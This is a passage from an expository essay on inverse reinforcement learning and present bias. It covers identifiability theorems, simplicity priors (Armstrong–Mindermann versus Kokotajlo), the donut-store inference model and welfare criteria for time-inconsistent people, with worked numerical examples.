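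Suppose a helper wants to know what the person would choose with δ = 0.95. If the person is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.526, which also makes d(1) about 0.5, this means setting β to 1. If the person wants the certificate, they should then invest, because −6 + 9.5 = 3.5. If they would merely be ashamed to skip, they should not, because investing is still worth −1. So the helper can know exactly how present-biased the person is and still not know whether correcting the bias means signing them up for the course.

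The right-hand column comes from adding 5 to the reward for investing and subtracting 10 from both exam rewards. The hyperbolic person gives the later change half weight, so the two changes cancel. With δ = 0.95 they add up to 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, which lowers the patient value of investing from 3.5 to −1. Any number x works in place of 5, as long as 2x is subtracted from both exam rewards. The patient value is then 3.5 − 0.9x, which can be any number.

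Skalse and Abate use the same device to prove their Theorem 9, which applies to every environment in which actions affect the chance of reaching some later situation that doesn't end the episode. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behavior under the person's discount function but different behavior under any discount function with a different d(1). The two reward functions can also have different optimal policies for an exponential discounter with discount factor δ, unless δ equals the person's d(1).

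Theorem 8 concerns discount functions that agree about the next period but not about later ones. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with δ = 0.5 both give the next period a weight of 1/2, but they give the period after that weights of 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. Suppose a person can stop now or carry on for two more periods. Adding 12 to the reward for stopping and 36 to the reward at the end of the wait doesn't affect the hyperbolic discounter's choice, since 36/3 is 12. For the exponential discounter, the 36 is worth only 9, so stopping gains 3 relative to carrying on. Theorem 8 guarantees that this problem occurs in some environment, and Theorem 9 covers nearly all environments.

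An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 would also behave identically under both columns of the table, so the difficulty isn't specific to present bias. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for exponential discounters. Even if the observer knows the person's δ exactly, reward functions that fit the behavior can rank policies in nearly opposite orders under any other δ, however close.

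A helper who accepts the person's discounting and only wants to correct their naivety faces a similar problem. The naive person who buys a gym membership and goes home would do the same if buying were worth 1, exercising −4 and its benefit 6. If they foresaw that they wouldn't exercise, someone with the original rewards would not buy, because an unused membership is worth −1 to them, while someone with the new rewards still would, because it is worth 1 to them. The helper therefore can't tell from the naive person's behavior whether foresight would stop them from buying.

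### Where the theorems stop

Skalse and Abate assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic discounting requires a limit like this because a reward of 1 in every period would otherwise be worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite total.

Even when episodes are certain to end eventually, a sophisticated agent may have no fixed choice that is consistent with what it expects to do later. In one example, an agent can begin a long wait for a reward of 100, or take 1 now and almost certainly face the same choice two periods later. If it expects to keep taking the 1, it does better to begin the wait, which is worth 3.33 against 3.01. If it expects to begin the wait next time, it does better to take the 1 first, which is worth about 4.1. A sophisticated agent therefore has to randomize.

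There is also no exact description of what behavior reveals about resolute agents, who judge everything from the starting point. Suppose such an agent can have 2 at once or 3 one period later. If the choice comes at the start, the options are worth 2 and 1.5, so the agent takes the 2. If it comes two periods in, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so the agent waits for the 3. Shifting this agent's values by an arbitrary amount at each date might require rewards that also depend on the date, which Skalse and Abate's reward functions do not allow.

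Theorems 8 and 9 show that a misleading reward function exists, not that it is likely. In the course example, the patient advice changes only if x is above 3.9, meaning the effort of investing is less than 2.1. A helper who knows that the course is hard work can rule this out. The theorems also cover only one environment at a time. If the exam came a period later, investing would be worth −2.7 to the person who wants the certificate and still −1 to the person who would be ashamed to skip, so their behavior would differ.

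### If the assumed discount function is wrong

Real observers have to estimate or assume the discount function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the standard models of exponential discounters, an observer must have δ exactly right to be sure that the inferred rewards have the same optimal policies as the true ones. They presumed that a nearly correct δ would lead to nearly correct policies, but left that question to later work.

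In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. Theorem 4 shows that if the observer's δ is wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the distance between the inferred rewards and the true ones.

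A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to wrong advice. Suppose an exponential discounter has δ = 0.95, and investing costs 9 now and brings 10 a period later, so it is worth 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. An observer who believes that δ is 0.94 could explain the same behavior by supposing that investing is like a loan, which brings 94.5 now and costs 100 next period, since this is also worth 94.5 − 94 = 0.5. If the observer later learns the right δ but keeps the inferred rewards, investing appears to be worth 94.5 − 95 = −0.5, and the observer would wrongly advise against it.

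If the helper instead keeps using 0.94, the error in δ and the error in the rewards cancel, and the advice is right, at least in the environment where the observer watched the person. An error of 0.01 led to bad advice here only because the inferred rewards were about 200 times larger than the net value of investing. Theorem 4 doesn't show how often an inference method would infer rewards like these.

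Errors in σ are less serious. Skalse and Abate point out that an observer who assumes the wrong σ for a noisily rational person gets every reward wrong by the same factor, which doesn't affect how policies rank. This holds only if the person is equally noisy in every decision.

Errors in d(1) can also be fairly harmless when the observer knows some of the rewards. Suppose the observer knows that sitting the exam is worth 10 and skipping it 0, and has to infer only the cost of investing. If they think d(1) is 0.6 when it is really 0.5, they infer a cost of 7 instead of 6, and a patient value of 2.5 instead of 3.5. They would advise against investing only if they thought d(1) was above 0.85.

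Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but warn that the true rewards must stay within the limits. Their 2022 paper gives the example of allowing only one step in the environment to have a reward. The result that δ must be exactly right then no longer applies, but only because δ no longer affects which policies are best, so the example is of little use for questions about patience. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a result like Theorem 4 holds for hyperbolic discounters. The loan example does apply to hyperbolic discounters, because with only one delay they can't be distinguished from exponential ones.

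### Choosing among all the rewards that fit

Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the behavior and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every reward function that fits and choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. This extends the minimum-regret rule from the choice between 10 and 15 to a set of possible rewards. They use the worst case because they don't assume probabilities for the reward functions.

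They do not list the behavior of present-biased people as a kind of evidence, but their rule needs only a set of possible rewards. Suppose a helper knows that the course costs between 0 and 6. The patient value of investing is then between −1.9 and 3.5. Always investing could lose 1.9, and never investing could lose 3.5. Investing with a probability of 65 percent limits the expected loss to 1.23, the lowest maximum of any policy.

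Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest guaranteed loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the decision at hand. If the helper learned that the course costs at least 3, investing would be worth at least 0.8. The helper should then always invest, so the uninformativeness would be zero. The helper would still not know the rewards, but that would no longer affect the advice.

If the helper knew nothing about the size of the rewards, every policy could lose an unlimited amount. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by restricting all rewards to between 0 and 1, so the advice may depend heavily on those limits. They acknowledge that the lowest limit on losses the helper can guarantee is sometimes too high to accept. The helper then has to gather more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

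Their algorithm has the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. For the course that costs between 0 and 6, the robust estimate of the patient value of investing is 0.8, the midpoint of the possible values, and could be wrong by up to 2.7 in either direction.

Even finding the set of rewards that fit the behavior is hard when there are many possible situations. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) report that in small environments, the amount of data needed grows at most with the square of the number of situations. They prove that when this number is very large or infinite, as in driving a car or flying a helicopter, no method can learn the set efficiently without further assumptions.

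They propose grading individual reward functions instead, according to how close the person's behavior comes to the best possible under each. If someone who wants the certificate never invests in the course, grading by a patient standard would favor the wrong account. Never investing falls 3.5 short of the best possible result if they want the certificate, but loses nothing if they would merely be ashamed to skip, so their present bias would be counted as evidence that they don't want the certificate. Lazzati and colleagues also allow for people who fall short of the best policy by a known margin. With a margin of 3.5 or more, both accounts would fit the behavior again.

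## Does preferring the simplest explanation settle it?

When several explanations fit a person's behavior equally well, an observer can still choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule can't settle everything that observation leaves open, including how patient the person is. They prove part of their case and conjecture the rest, and most of the later dispute is about the conjecture.

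### How to measure simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because one line of code prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost always have a complexity close to a million bits because no program does much better than listing them. A *simplicity prior* turns these lengths into probabilities, usually by halving the probability for each extra bit. An explanation that is 10 bits longer than its rival then starts out about a thousand times less probable.

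Simplicity priors get around many other no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose an observer has seen "01" a thousand times in a row. If every continuation is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, and no method beats guessing. Under a simplicity prior, the pattern will probably continue, because a program that prints "01" forever is shorter than one that must also specify where to stop and what to print instead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2014 paper by Tom Everitt, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that applies this idea to search algorithms.

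In problems like this one, the explanations make different predictions about something the observer hasn't seen yet, so later evidence can correct a bad choice. The explanations that remain in Theorem 1 all predict the same behavior, so observing more behavior can't correct a bad choice among them.

Length also depends on the programming language. Anyone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for their favorite explanation. The lengths of the same explanation in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be made as large as one likes by the choice of languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations take little code, such as applying a planner to a reward function or putting a minus sign in front of both. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

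### Three explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* decompositions, which fit any policy because each is built from that policy. The last column shows each one for someone who takes 10 now over 15 later.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the person took the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns the observed policy, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | They want nothing and act by rote |
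| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | They wanted to do exactly that |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | They wanted to avoid exactly that |

By Proposition 7, all three are almost as short as any decomposition that fits, provided the language is reasonable. The proof starts with the shortest decomposition that fits. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into one of the degenerate decompositions. If those instructions take at most c bits, the degenerate decomposition is at most c bits longer than the shortest one.

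Proposition 8 concerns reversal. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R),

and the reversed pair produces the same policy as the original. Reversing costs only two minus signs. A person who competently pursues what they want is therefore about as simple to describe as a person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

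Both proofs follow directly from the definitions, but they allow the degenerate decompositions to be up to c bits longer than the shortest one. If c is 100, a prior that halves the probability for each bit could make them 10³⁰ times less probable than the shortest. Proposition 7 doesn't identify the shortest decomposition. If that decomposition is the correct account of the person, an observer who follows Occam's razor will choose correctly.

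The gap is probably smaller for reversal, and it could go in either direction. A program that computes losses and picks the smallest does the same work as one that computes rewards and picks the largest. Which program is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the smallest number or the largest.

### Why the intended decomposition might be longer

The intended decomposition is the one people would endorse, meaning that it matches human judgments about what the person wants and where they go wrong. To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that its length is well above the minimum. They state this as Conjecture 9 and support it with three arguments. They can't prove it because a proof would require a precise definition of "endorse", which would probably solve the original problem.

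One argument is that the intended decomposition has to describe biases in great detail. *Anchoring*, for example, is the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and each product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judging that someone has made a mistake can feel easy without being simple to describe, just as social skills feel easy but are very hard to write as a program.

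Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the observer has to make many choices that the policy doesn't determine. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A decomposition that matches one person's judgments therefore also contains information about that person's culture, personality and recent conversations.

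Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior and have not found one.

### Counting computing time

Length may be the wrong measure of simplicity for a human mind, which has limited time to think. To find the rewarded action, the greedy planner in the table has to check every action by running the whole policy, so with 100 possible actions it runs the policy 100 times.

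In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalize slow programs:

Kt = length + log(running time)

KT = length + running time

Running 100 times as long adds only about 7 bits to a program's penalty under Kt, if the logarithm is to base 2, but the added penalty can be enormous under KT. Neither measure excludes the planner that ignores rewards, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Nor does either measure exclude the greedy and anti-greedy planners if they can read the code of the reward function. They can then detect that the code only checks for agreement with a policy, and run that policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann call this result Proposition 10 and only sketch its proof.

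Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate decomposition has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but an explanation could still describe the person as acting by rote in half of all situations and as greedy in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann say that most suggestions of this kind come from a wish to avoid the theorem, not from any theory of planners and rewards.

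### What the shortest explanation implies about patience

The greedy planner chooses actions only for their immediate rewards, so using it to explain behavior means assuming that everyone cares only about the present. On that assumption, someone who pays into a pension for forty years must enjoy each payment and never think about retirement.

The explanation would still fit if the observer replaced the greedy planner with one that looks ahead. If following the policy earns a reward of 1 in every period and anything else earns 0, no other plan earns more in any period, so the policy is optimal under every discount function. The person also never has a reason to abandon a plan, so present bias disappears. An observer who wants the shortest explanation would use whichever discount function takes the fewest bits to write down, and would therefore assign the same one to a miser and a spendthrift.

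This works in problems that continue whatever the person does. If following the policy ends the problem, as going home does in the gym example, departing from it may be worth more. Stopping gives a reward of 1, while carrying on might give 0 now and 1 in each of the next two periods. That is worth δ + δ² today, which is more than 1 if δ is above 0.62. The observer can avoid this by assigning a reward of 0 to following the policy and −1 to departing from it, since no plan is then worth more than 0.

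Simplicity also affects the choice between more plausible explanations. In the 10-or-15 example, describing the sound but impatient planner takes one number, δ = 0.6, while describing the patient forecaster takes two, δ = 0.95 and f = 0.632, and an instruction to shrink the forecasts. If the extra parts take 20 bits, the simplicity prior makes impatience about a million times more probable. A helper who trusted this prior would hand over the 10 with near certainty, even if the person was patient.

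An observer who reasoned this way about everyone would treat all impatience as a preference. Armstrong makes the general point in a talk, saying that the simplest explanations of human behavior tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". On that view, every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available to them.

But the million-to-one odds depend on which patient person we consider. Someone with δ = 1 and f = 0.6 makes the same choices, and this explanation also needs only one number. The two programs differ only in whether the 0.6 belongs to the values or to the planner. A simplicity prior therefore counts against mixtures of impatience and error, but it gives little reason to choose between pure impatience and pure error. The same is true of the person who reverses with distance, because the description includes β = 0.6 once, whether in the values or in the planner.

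### The reply that simplicity may be enough

On October 7, 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Armstrong and Mindermann in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. He accepts their propositions about degenerate decompositions but thinks the case for their conjecture is weak.

Kokotajlo proposes the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended decomposition is the shortest way to generate the policy. This is compatible with Proposition 7. Any degenerate decomposition has to contain a program for the policy. If the shortest such program runs the intended planner on the intended reward function, every degenerate decomposition contains the intended one plus a few extra instructions, so an observer looking for the shortest explanation would find the intended one first.

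He answers each of the three arguments for the conjecture:

- The intended decomposition may be very complex, but so is human behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that it is more complex than the shortest program for that behavior.
- A decomposition contains information that the policy lacks, but so does any particular way of generating the policy, including the shortest.
- Nobody has found a simple method, but physicists haven't finished their work either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics.

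Kokotajlo's other objection is that the argument would prove too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with initial conditions and laws that turn each state into the next. That history also has degenerate explanations. In one, the universe starts as an empty void and a single law specifies everything that happens. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest explanation, because each can use it to specify the history.

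The degenerate explanations of physics would also lead to bad decisions. Kokotajlo asks whether any nuclear weapons would have been launched if someone had posted the launch codes on the internet. To answer, we change the conditions, keep the laws the same, and work out what follows. If the only law is that the actual history happens, changing the conditions makes no difference, so posting the codes seems harmless. Most people think Occam's razor can rule out such laws, and Kokotajlo sees no reason why it should work less well for explanations of human behavior.

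Kokotajlo doesn't actually believe the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. One of his worries is that the shortest program for a person's policy might have nothing to do with how the person thinks. For example, it could simulate a simple universe until its inhabitants wrote out the policy, and then copy it. That program would take an enormous amount of time to run, so he suspects that a prior that penalizes slow programs would work better. He also expects that a good theory of the brain won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, and that people will have to argue about which parts an AI should respect and which it should improve on.

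### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong agreed in a reply in the comments that the first half of the argument has much stronger formal support than the conjecture. He said the three degenerate decompositions don't worry him much, because two bits of information would exclude them. But other explanations that are almost as bad would take their place, and by the time an observer had excluded them all, they would have more or less written out the intended decomposition by hand.

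His main argument concerns information about biases. From the intended planner and reward function, one can calculate how far the person falls short of the best action in every situation. The result is a long and irregular list. For the degenerate decompositions, the list is trivial, because the person either never falls short or falls short by the same amount every time. The intended decomposition must therefore be long enough to generate both the policy and the list. Leaving out small constants,

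K(planner, rewards) ≥ K(policy, list of biases) ≥ K(policy).

Armstrong compares this to compressed files. A file that unzips to a picture and a second, complicated picture must be larger than a file that unzips to the first picture alone, as long as the two pictures are at least partly independent.

Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the second picture were a mirror image of the first, the file would hardly grow. Likewise, if the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner and reward function, a few more bits are enough to extract the list of biases, and the second inequality is close to an equality. Armstrong conceded that this is possible, but said that someone would have to show it, and that the failure so far to find a simple route from behavior to biases is evidence against it.

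Centuries of failure to find a short answer seem to be weak evidence that none exists. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and that program can be extremely hard to find. A thousand pages of text encrypted with a good cipher look random to anyone without the key, although a short program may generate them. No general method can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object.

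Armstrong restated the argument in 2021 in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy does. A reply on that page to a commenter who doubted this adds that "always fully rational" explains all human behavior and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. The claim about simplicity is wrong if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true. A reward function that makes every action optimal has to reproduce all of the person's odd behavior, and the shortest way to do that would be to run the intended decomposition inside it.

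A companion piece by Armstrong (2021), *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates the idea with someone bidding for milk or dark chocolate. The highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, so a rational bidder offers exactly what the chocolate is worth to them. Suppose the person also bids more after hearing a large number. An observer can work out the size of the effect from the bids, but can't tell whether the number distorts the bidder's judgment or makes the chocolate more enjoyable. Most people would call it a distortion, but would call paying more for better-tasting chocolate a preference. Armstrong claims that this judgment adds information that the bids don't contain.

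### Is a person like a universe?

Armstrong also rejects the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, which corresponds to working out a person's policy. With unlimited data and computing power, they would succeed. The observer in Theorem 1 already knows the policy and still has to divide it into values and planning.

Kokotajlo answered that someone who knew the whole history of the universe would also have to divide it into laws and conditions to answer questions like the one about launch codes. One commenter partly agreed, and doubted that simplicity alone would be enough to find laws that could be used to answer such questions. But this commenter expected that physics really does work by some simple set of laws, and said it would be astonishing if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove what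 they did.

Another commenter pointed out that laws of nature turn each state of the world into the next, so history contains a vast number of examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. The true laws are much shorter than a list of events because they apply so many times. An observer of a person sees only one policy, never the reward function behind it, and has no comparable record of that person's planner working on many different sets of values. This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases.

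Other kinds of repetition in a person's behavior may help, such as the hyperbolic pattern that Enke and colleagues found both with and without delays. A program that uses one rule for both cases is shorter than one that uses a separate rule for each, so the simpler explanation is a common cause. But the observer can describe that rule as being about what the person wants or about how they misjudge things, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

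A few months before Kokotajlo's reply, a commenter called Veedrac suggested that even if simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward function from their opposites, it might distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably fails. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answers that a person's preferences are an interpretation observers choose, not a fact about the world. If he is right, there is no true decomposition for Occam's razor to find, even in the person's brain. Kokotajlo was less sure that there is no fact about a person's preferences, but didn't think his argument depended on it.

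Neither side has proved its claim about the length of the intended decomposition. Both doubt that simplicity is enough, but they disagree about whether Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a good reason for that doubt. Kokotajlo tests this with the example of someone who says they care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. One explanation is that they do care, with a separate excuse for each failing. A much shorter one, which Kokotajlo is inclined to accept, is that they want people to think they care. The same reasoning would count against someone who says they want to save for retirement but never does. Whether that is fair depends on whether people really have that many separate failings.

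After Armstrong's talk, Daniel Filan suggested that he was using too thin a notion of preference, in which anything in a person's head that affects their decisions could count. Armstrong agreed that observers need a richer notion. He said that each assumption about how preferences work rules out a huge number of explanations, but that the loose assumptions in his talk don't rule out nearly enough.

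## Does assuming that people share certain biases settle it?

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. If a man announces every Monday that he is giving up cigarettes and buys a packet every Tuesday, most people who know him will think he has a weakness for cigarettes rather than a desire to break promises. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they didn't get from watching behavior. If researchers could write down these normative assumptions and give them to a program, it might then infer the rest from data.

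Simplicity is too weak an assumption for this purpose. Noisy rationality is too strong, because it treats every departure from the best action as random, when many follow a pattern. Assuming that people share certain patterns, such as present bias, might be about right.

The argument shows that people share premises, but not that the premises are true. If all observers regarded impatience as a weakness, they would agree about who was weak. They would also agree if they all regarded it as a matter of taste, but they would conclude that nobody was weak. Agreement could still be useful to someone designing a helper, since a helper that judged people roughly as their friends do would at least make mistakes that people are familiar with.

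### A walk past the donut store

Evans and colleagues built two such premises into a program: people can have false beliefs, and they can discount hyperbolically. The agents in their model are noisily rational. They differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount (k), how noisily they choose (σ), and whether they are naive, sophisticated or don't discount at all. If θ stands for all of this, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each kind of agent once the observer has seen it take a path:

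P(θ | path) ∝ P(path | θ) × P(θ)

The middle term comes from simulating the agent to find how often it would take that path. The last term is the prior, the probability of each kind of agent before any behavior is observed. Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over a limited range.

The main example is a walk to lunch. The map shows a vegetarian cafe and two identical donut stores. The first store, D1, is near the start. The second, D2, is slightly farther away and just off the shortest route to the cafe. Alice starts along that route but turns off at D2 and eats donuts. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2. Alice's walk is a poor plan whichever food she prefers, because D1 was closer if she wanted donuts, and she should have kept going if she wanted the cafe.

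Some invented numbers show how hyperbolic discounting explains both walks. Let k = 1. Donuts give 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while the cafe gives nothing on arrival and 10 one step later.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 3 | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 |
| D2 | 4 | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 |
| Cafe by the short route | 6 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Cafe by the detour | 8 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

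Alice is naive, so she takes the short route toward the cafe. After three steps she reaches the turning for D2. The donuts are one step away and worth 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33, while the cafe is three steps away and worth 10/5 = 2, so she turns. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end at D2, which makes it worth only 0.67, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go to D1.

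The observer has to work backward from choices to preferences. Suppose everything is known except the cafe's later benefit, c. A naive Alice sets off for the cafe only if c/8 is more than 0.9, and turns aside only if c/5 is less than 2.33, so c must be between 7.2 and about 11.7. For a sophisticated Beth, c must be between 9 and about 11.7, because below 9 she would have gone to D1, and above 11.7 she could have trusted herself on the short route. Evans and colleagues' program similarly infers that Alice's choices are either very noisy or naive, and that if she is naive, she likes the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

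Such a narrow range counts against an explanation, because Bayes' rule favors explanations that work for a wider range of tastes. If c could be anything from 0 to 20, only 22 percent of the naive agents would walk as Alice did, and only 13 percent of the sophisticated ones would walk as Beth did. Beth may instead have wanted to eat at a noodle shop on her route and not known that it was closed. That explanation works for almost any agent who strongly prefers noodles and believes that the shop is open.

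### Comparing the program with people

In the first of three experiments, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

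The second experiment gave people less information. They saw no earlier walks and weren't told that the walker knew the map. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, suggesting, for example, that Alice hadn't known about D1 or that she liked D2 better. The program's three highest-scoring explanations for each walk were also the people's top three.

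In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once, reaching the cafe by Beth's detour. The program gave a 59 percent probability that this walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the people thought so too. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency would have concluded that the walker preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a degree of confidence and the second is a share of people. With only 50 people, 54 percent is also hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, many of these people were clearly not just counting visits.

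All three experiments check the program's inferences against people's judgments rather than against true preferences. Alice and Beth exist only as lines on a map, so nobody can find out what they really wanted. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for further work.

The program also can't test its definition of a preference as what the walker would value without discounting. If Alice's discounting is part of what she values, then she preferred the donuts when she reached the turning, and she got them. Observing more walks would not show whether her discounting is a bias or part of what she values.

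### When a model of bias helps and when it harms

If the assumptions about bias are right, a person's mistakes can make their wishes easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan demonstrate this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people. With real people, they would have had to rely on the assumptions they wanted to test to infer the true rewards.

In one simulation, a driver merging into traffic has one of four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges. An observer who knew the planning horizon typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50 percent after watching the three-step driver, but only 25 percent, the same as guessing, after watching the seven-step driver.

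Chan, Critch and Dragan also prove that rational behavior can reveal nothing about the reward function in cases where irrational behavior reveals it completely. In one such case, with only two actions, a noisily rational person's choice frequencies show how much better one action is than the other, while a perfect planner's choices don't. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of bias they tried, including hyperbolic discounting, could be more informative than rational behavior, but only if the observer knew both the kind of bias and its strength.

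An observer with the wrong model can do worse than one who ignores the behavior. Suppose a person can choose either a nearby reward worth 1 or a distant reward worth 0 or 4, and the observer considers those two values equally likely. The person looks only a few steps ahead and never considers the distant reward, so they take the nearby one in either case. An observer who knows this learns nothing from the choice and still puts the probability that the distant reward is worth 4 at 50 percent. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with σ = 1 and no discounting expects the person to pass up the distant reward only 5 percent of the time if it is worth 4, but about 73 percent of the time if it is worth 0. This observer's probability that the distant reward is worth 4 falls to 6 percent after one choice and to about one in 3,700 after three.

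A roughly correct model of people's biases may be enough. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed that people make only random errors. Even mistaking a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

Even a roughly correct model can be hard to find with real data. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a person who makes 30 daily decisions, each with a small present bias. A researcher with monthly data who treats the month as a single decision will find enormous impatience, and will wrongly predict how the person chooses between a benefit now and one in a month. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn against using present bias to explain differences that have simpler causes. They think differences in how much people smoke, for example, are far more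 likely to reflect tastes, prices and the influence of friends than differences in β.

### Is β a mistake?

In the simulations, the researchers decided in advance which discount factor was correct. Many economists make a similar decision about real people when they adopt the *long-run criterion*, which sets β to 1 and judges a person's welfare by their δ. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who favor it, describe it as the person's own view from an earlier date, when β has no effect on the choice. The criterion relies on a preference that the person has, though not at the moment of acting.

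Some early writers proposed treating the person at each date as a separate self, and calling an outcome better only if no self would object. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that this rule and the long-run criterion frequently agree, which is one reason they expect the long-run criterion to prevail. The task that costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday is an example. With β = 0.5, the naive person does it on Saturday. The Thursday self counts that as a cost of 1.125 and would rather do the task at once at a cost of 1, and the later selves would rather the work were already done. All the selves therefore prefer Thursday to Saturday, and the long-run criterion also ranks Thursday higher.

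However, the selves don't always agree. If the task can be done on Thursday or Friday, the Thursday self counts Friday's cost as 0.75 and wants to wait, while the Friday self wants the task to have been done on Thursday. The long-run criterion goes against the Thursday self's preference. It also goes against the preference of the present self of the person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, who takes 10 now over 15 next period. If that self has to wait, it loses 1.45 by its own reckoning, and a later self gets the benefit.

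The evidence that people give the present special weight is stronger than the evidence that they are wrong to do so. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If this person discounted exponentially, they would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year, since 0.99³⁶⁵ is about 0.026. Nobody is that impatient, so noticeable impatience over a single day suggests a β below 1. But the calculation would be the same if β reflected what the person values rather than a bias.

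Naivety is easier to call a mistake. Someone who predicts hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow, and never does, is wrong every time. But correcting their predictions would only make them sophisticated, without changing their β.

### Letting both choices count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that choices alone can't justify the long-run criterion. Someone might prefer salad to pizza when choosing a day ahead, but pizza to salad at lunch. Some people would trust the earlier choice because distance protects it from temptation. Others would trust the later one because they think people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Both views are consistent with the same two choices, so the choices can't show which view is right.

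The conflict disappears if we treat "pizza chosen at lunch" and "pizza chosen a day ahead" as different goods. But a helper who picks the person's lunch would then provide a third good, "pizza chosen by the helper", and we couldn't infer its value from either of the person's choices.

Bernheim and Rangel propose counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose the person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 chooses between 10 and a larger reward one period later. If the later reward is below 10.53, they take the 10 however far away the two rewards are. If it is above 17.54, they always wait. Between these values, their choice depends on when they make it, so this rule doesn't rank the options. Under the long-run criterion, waiting is better whenever the later reward is above 10.53.

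Bernheim and Rangel accept that an observer may have good reasons to disregard some choices, for instance because the person was confused or manipulated. They also describe refinements of their own approach that would support the long-run criterion. But they argue that the reasons for disregarding a choice have to come from somewhere other than the pattern of choices.

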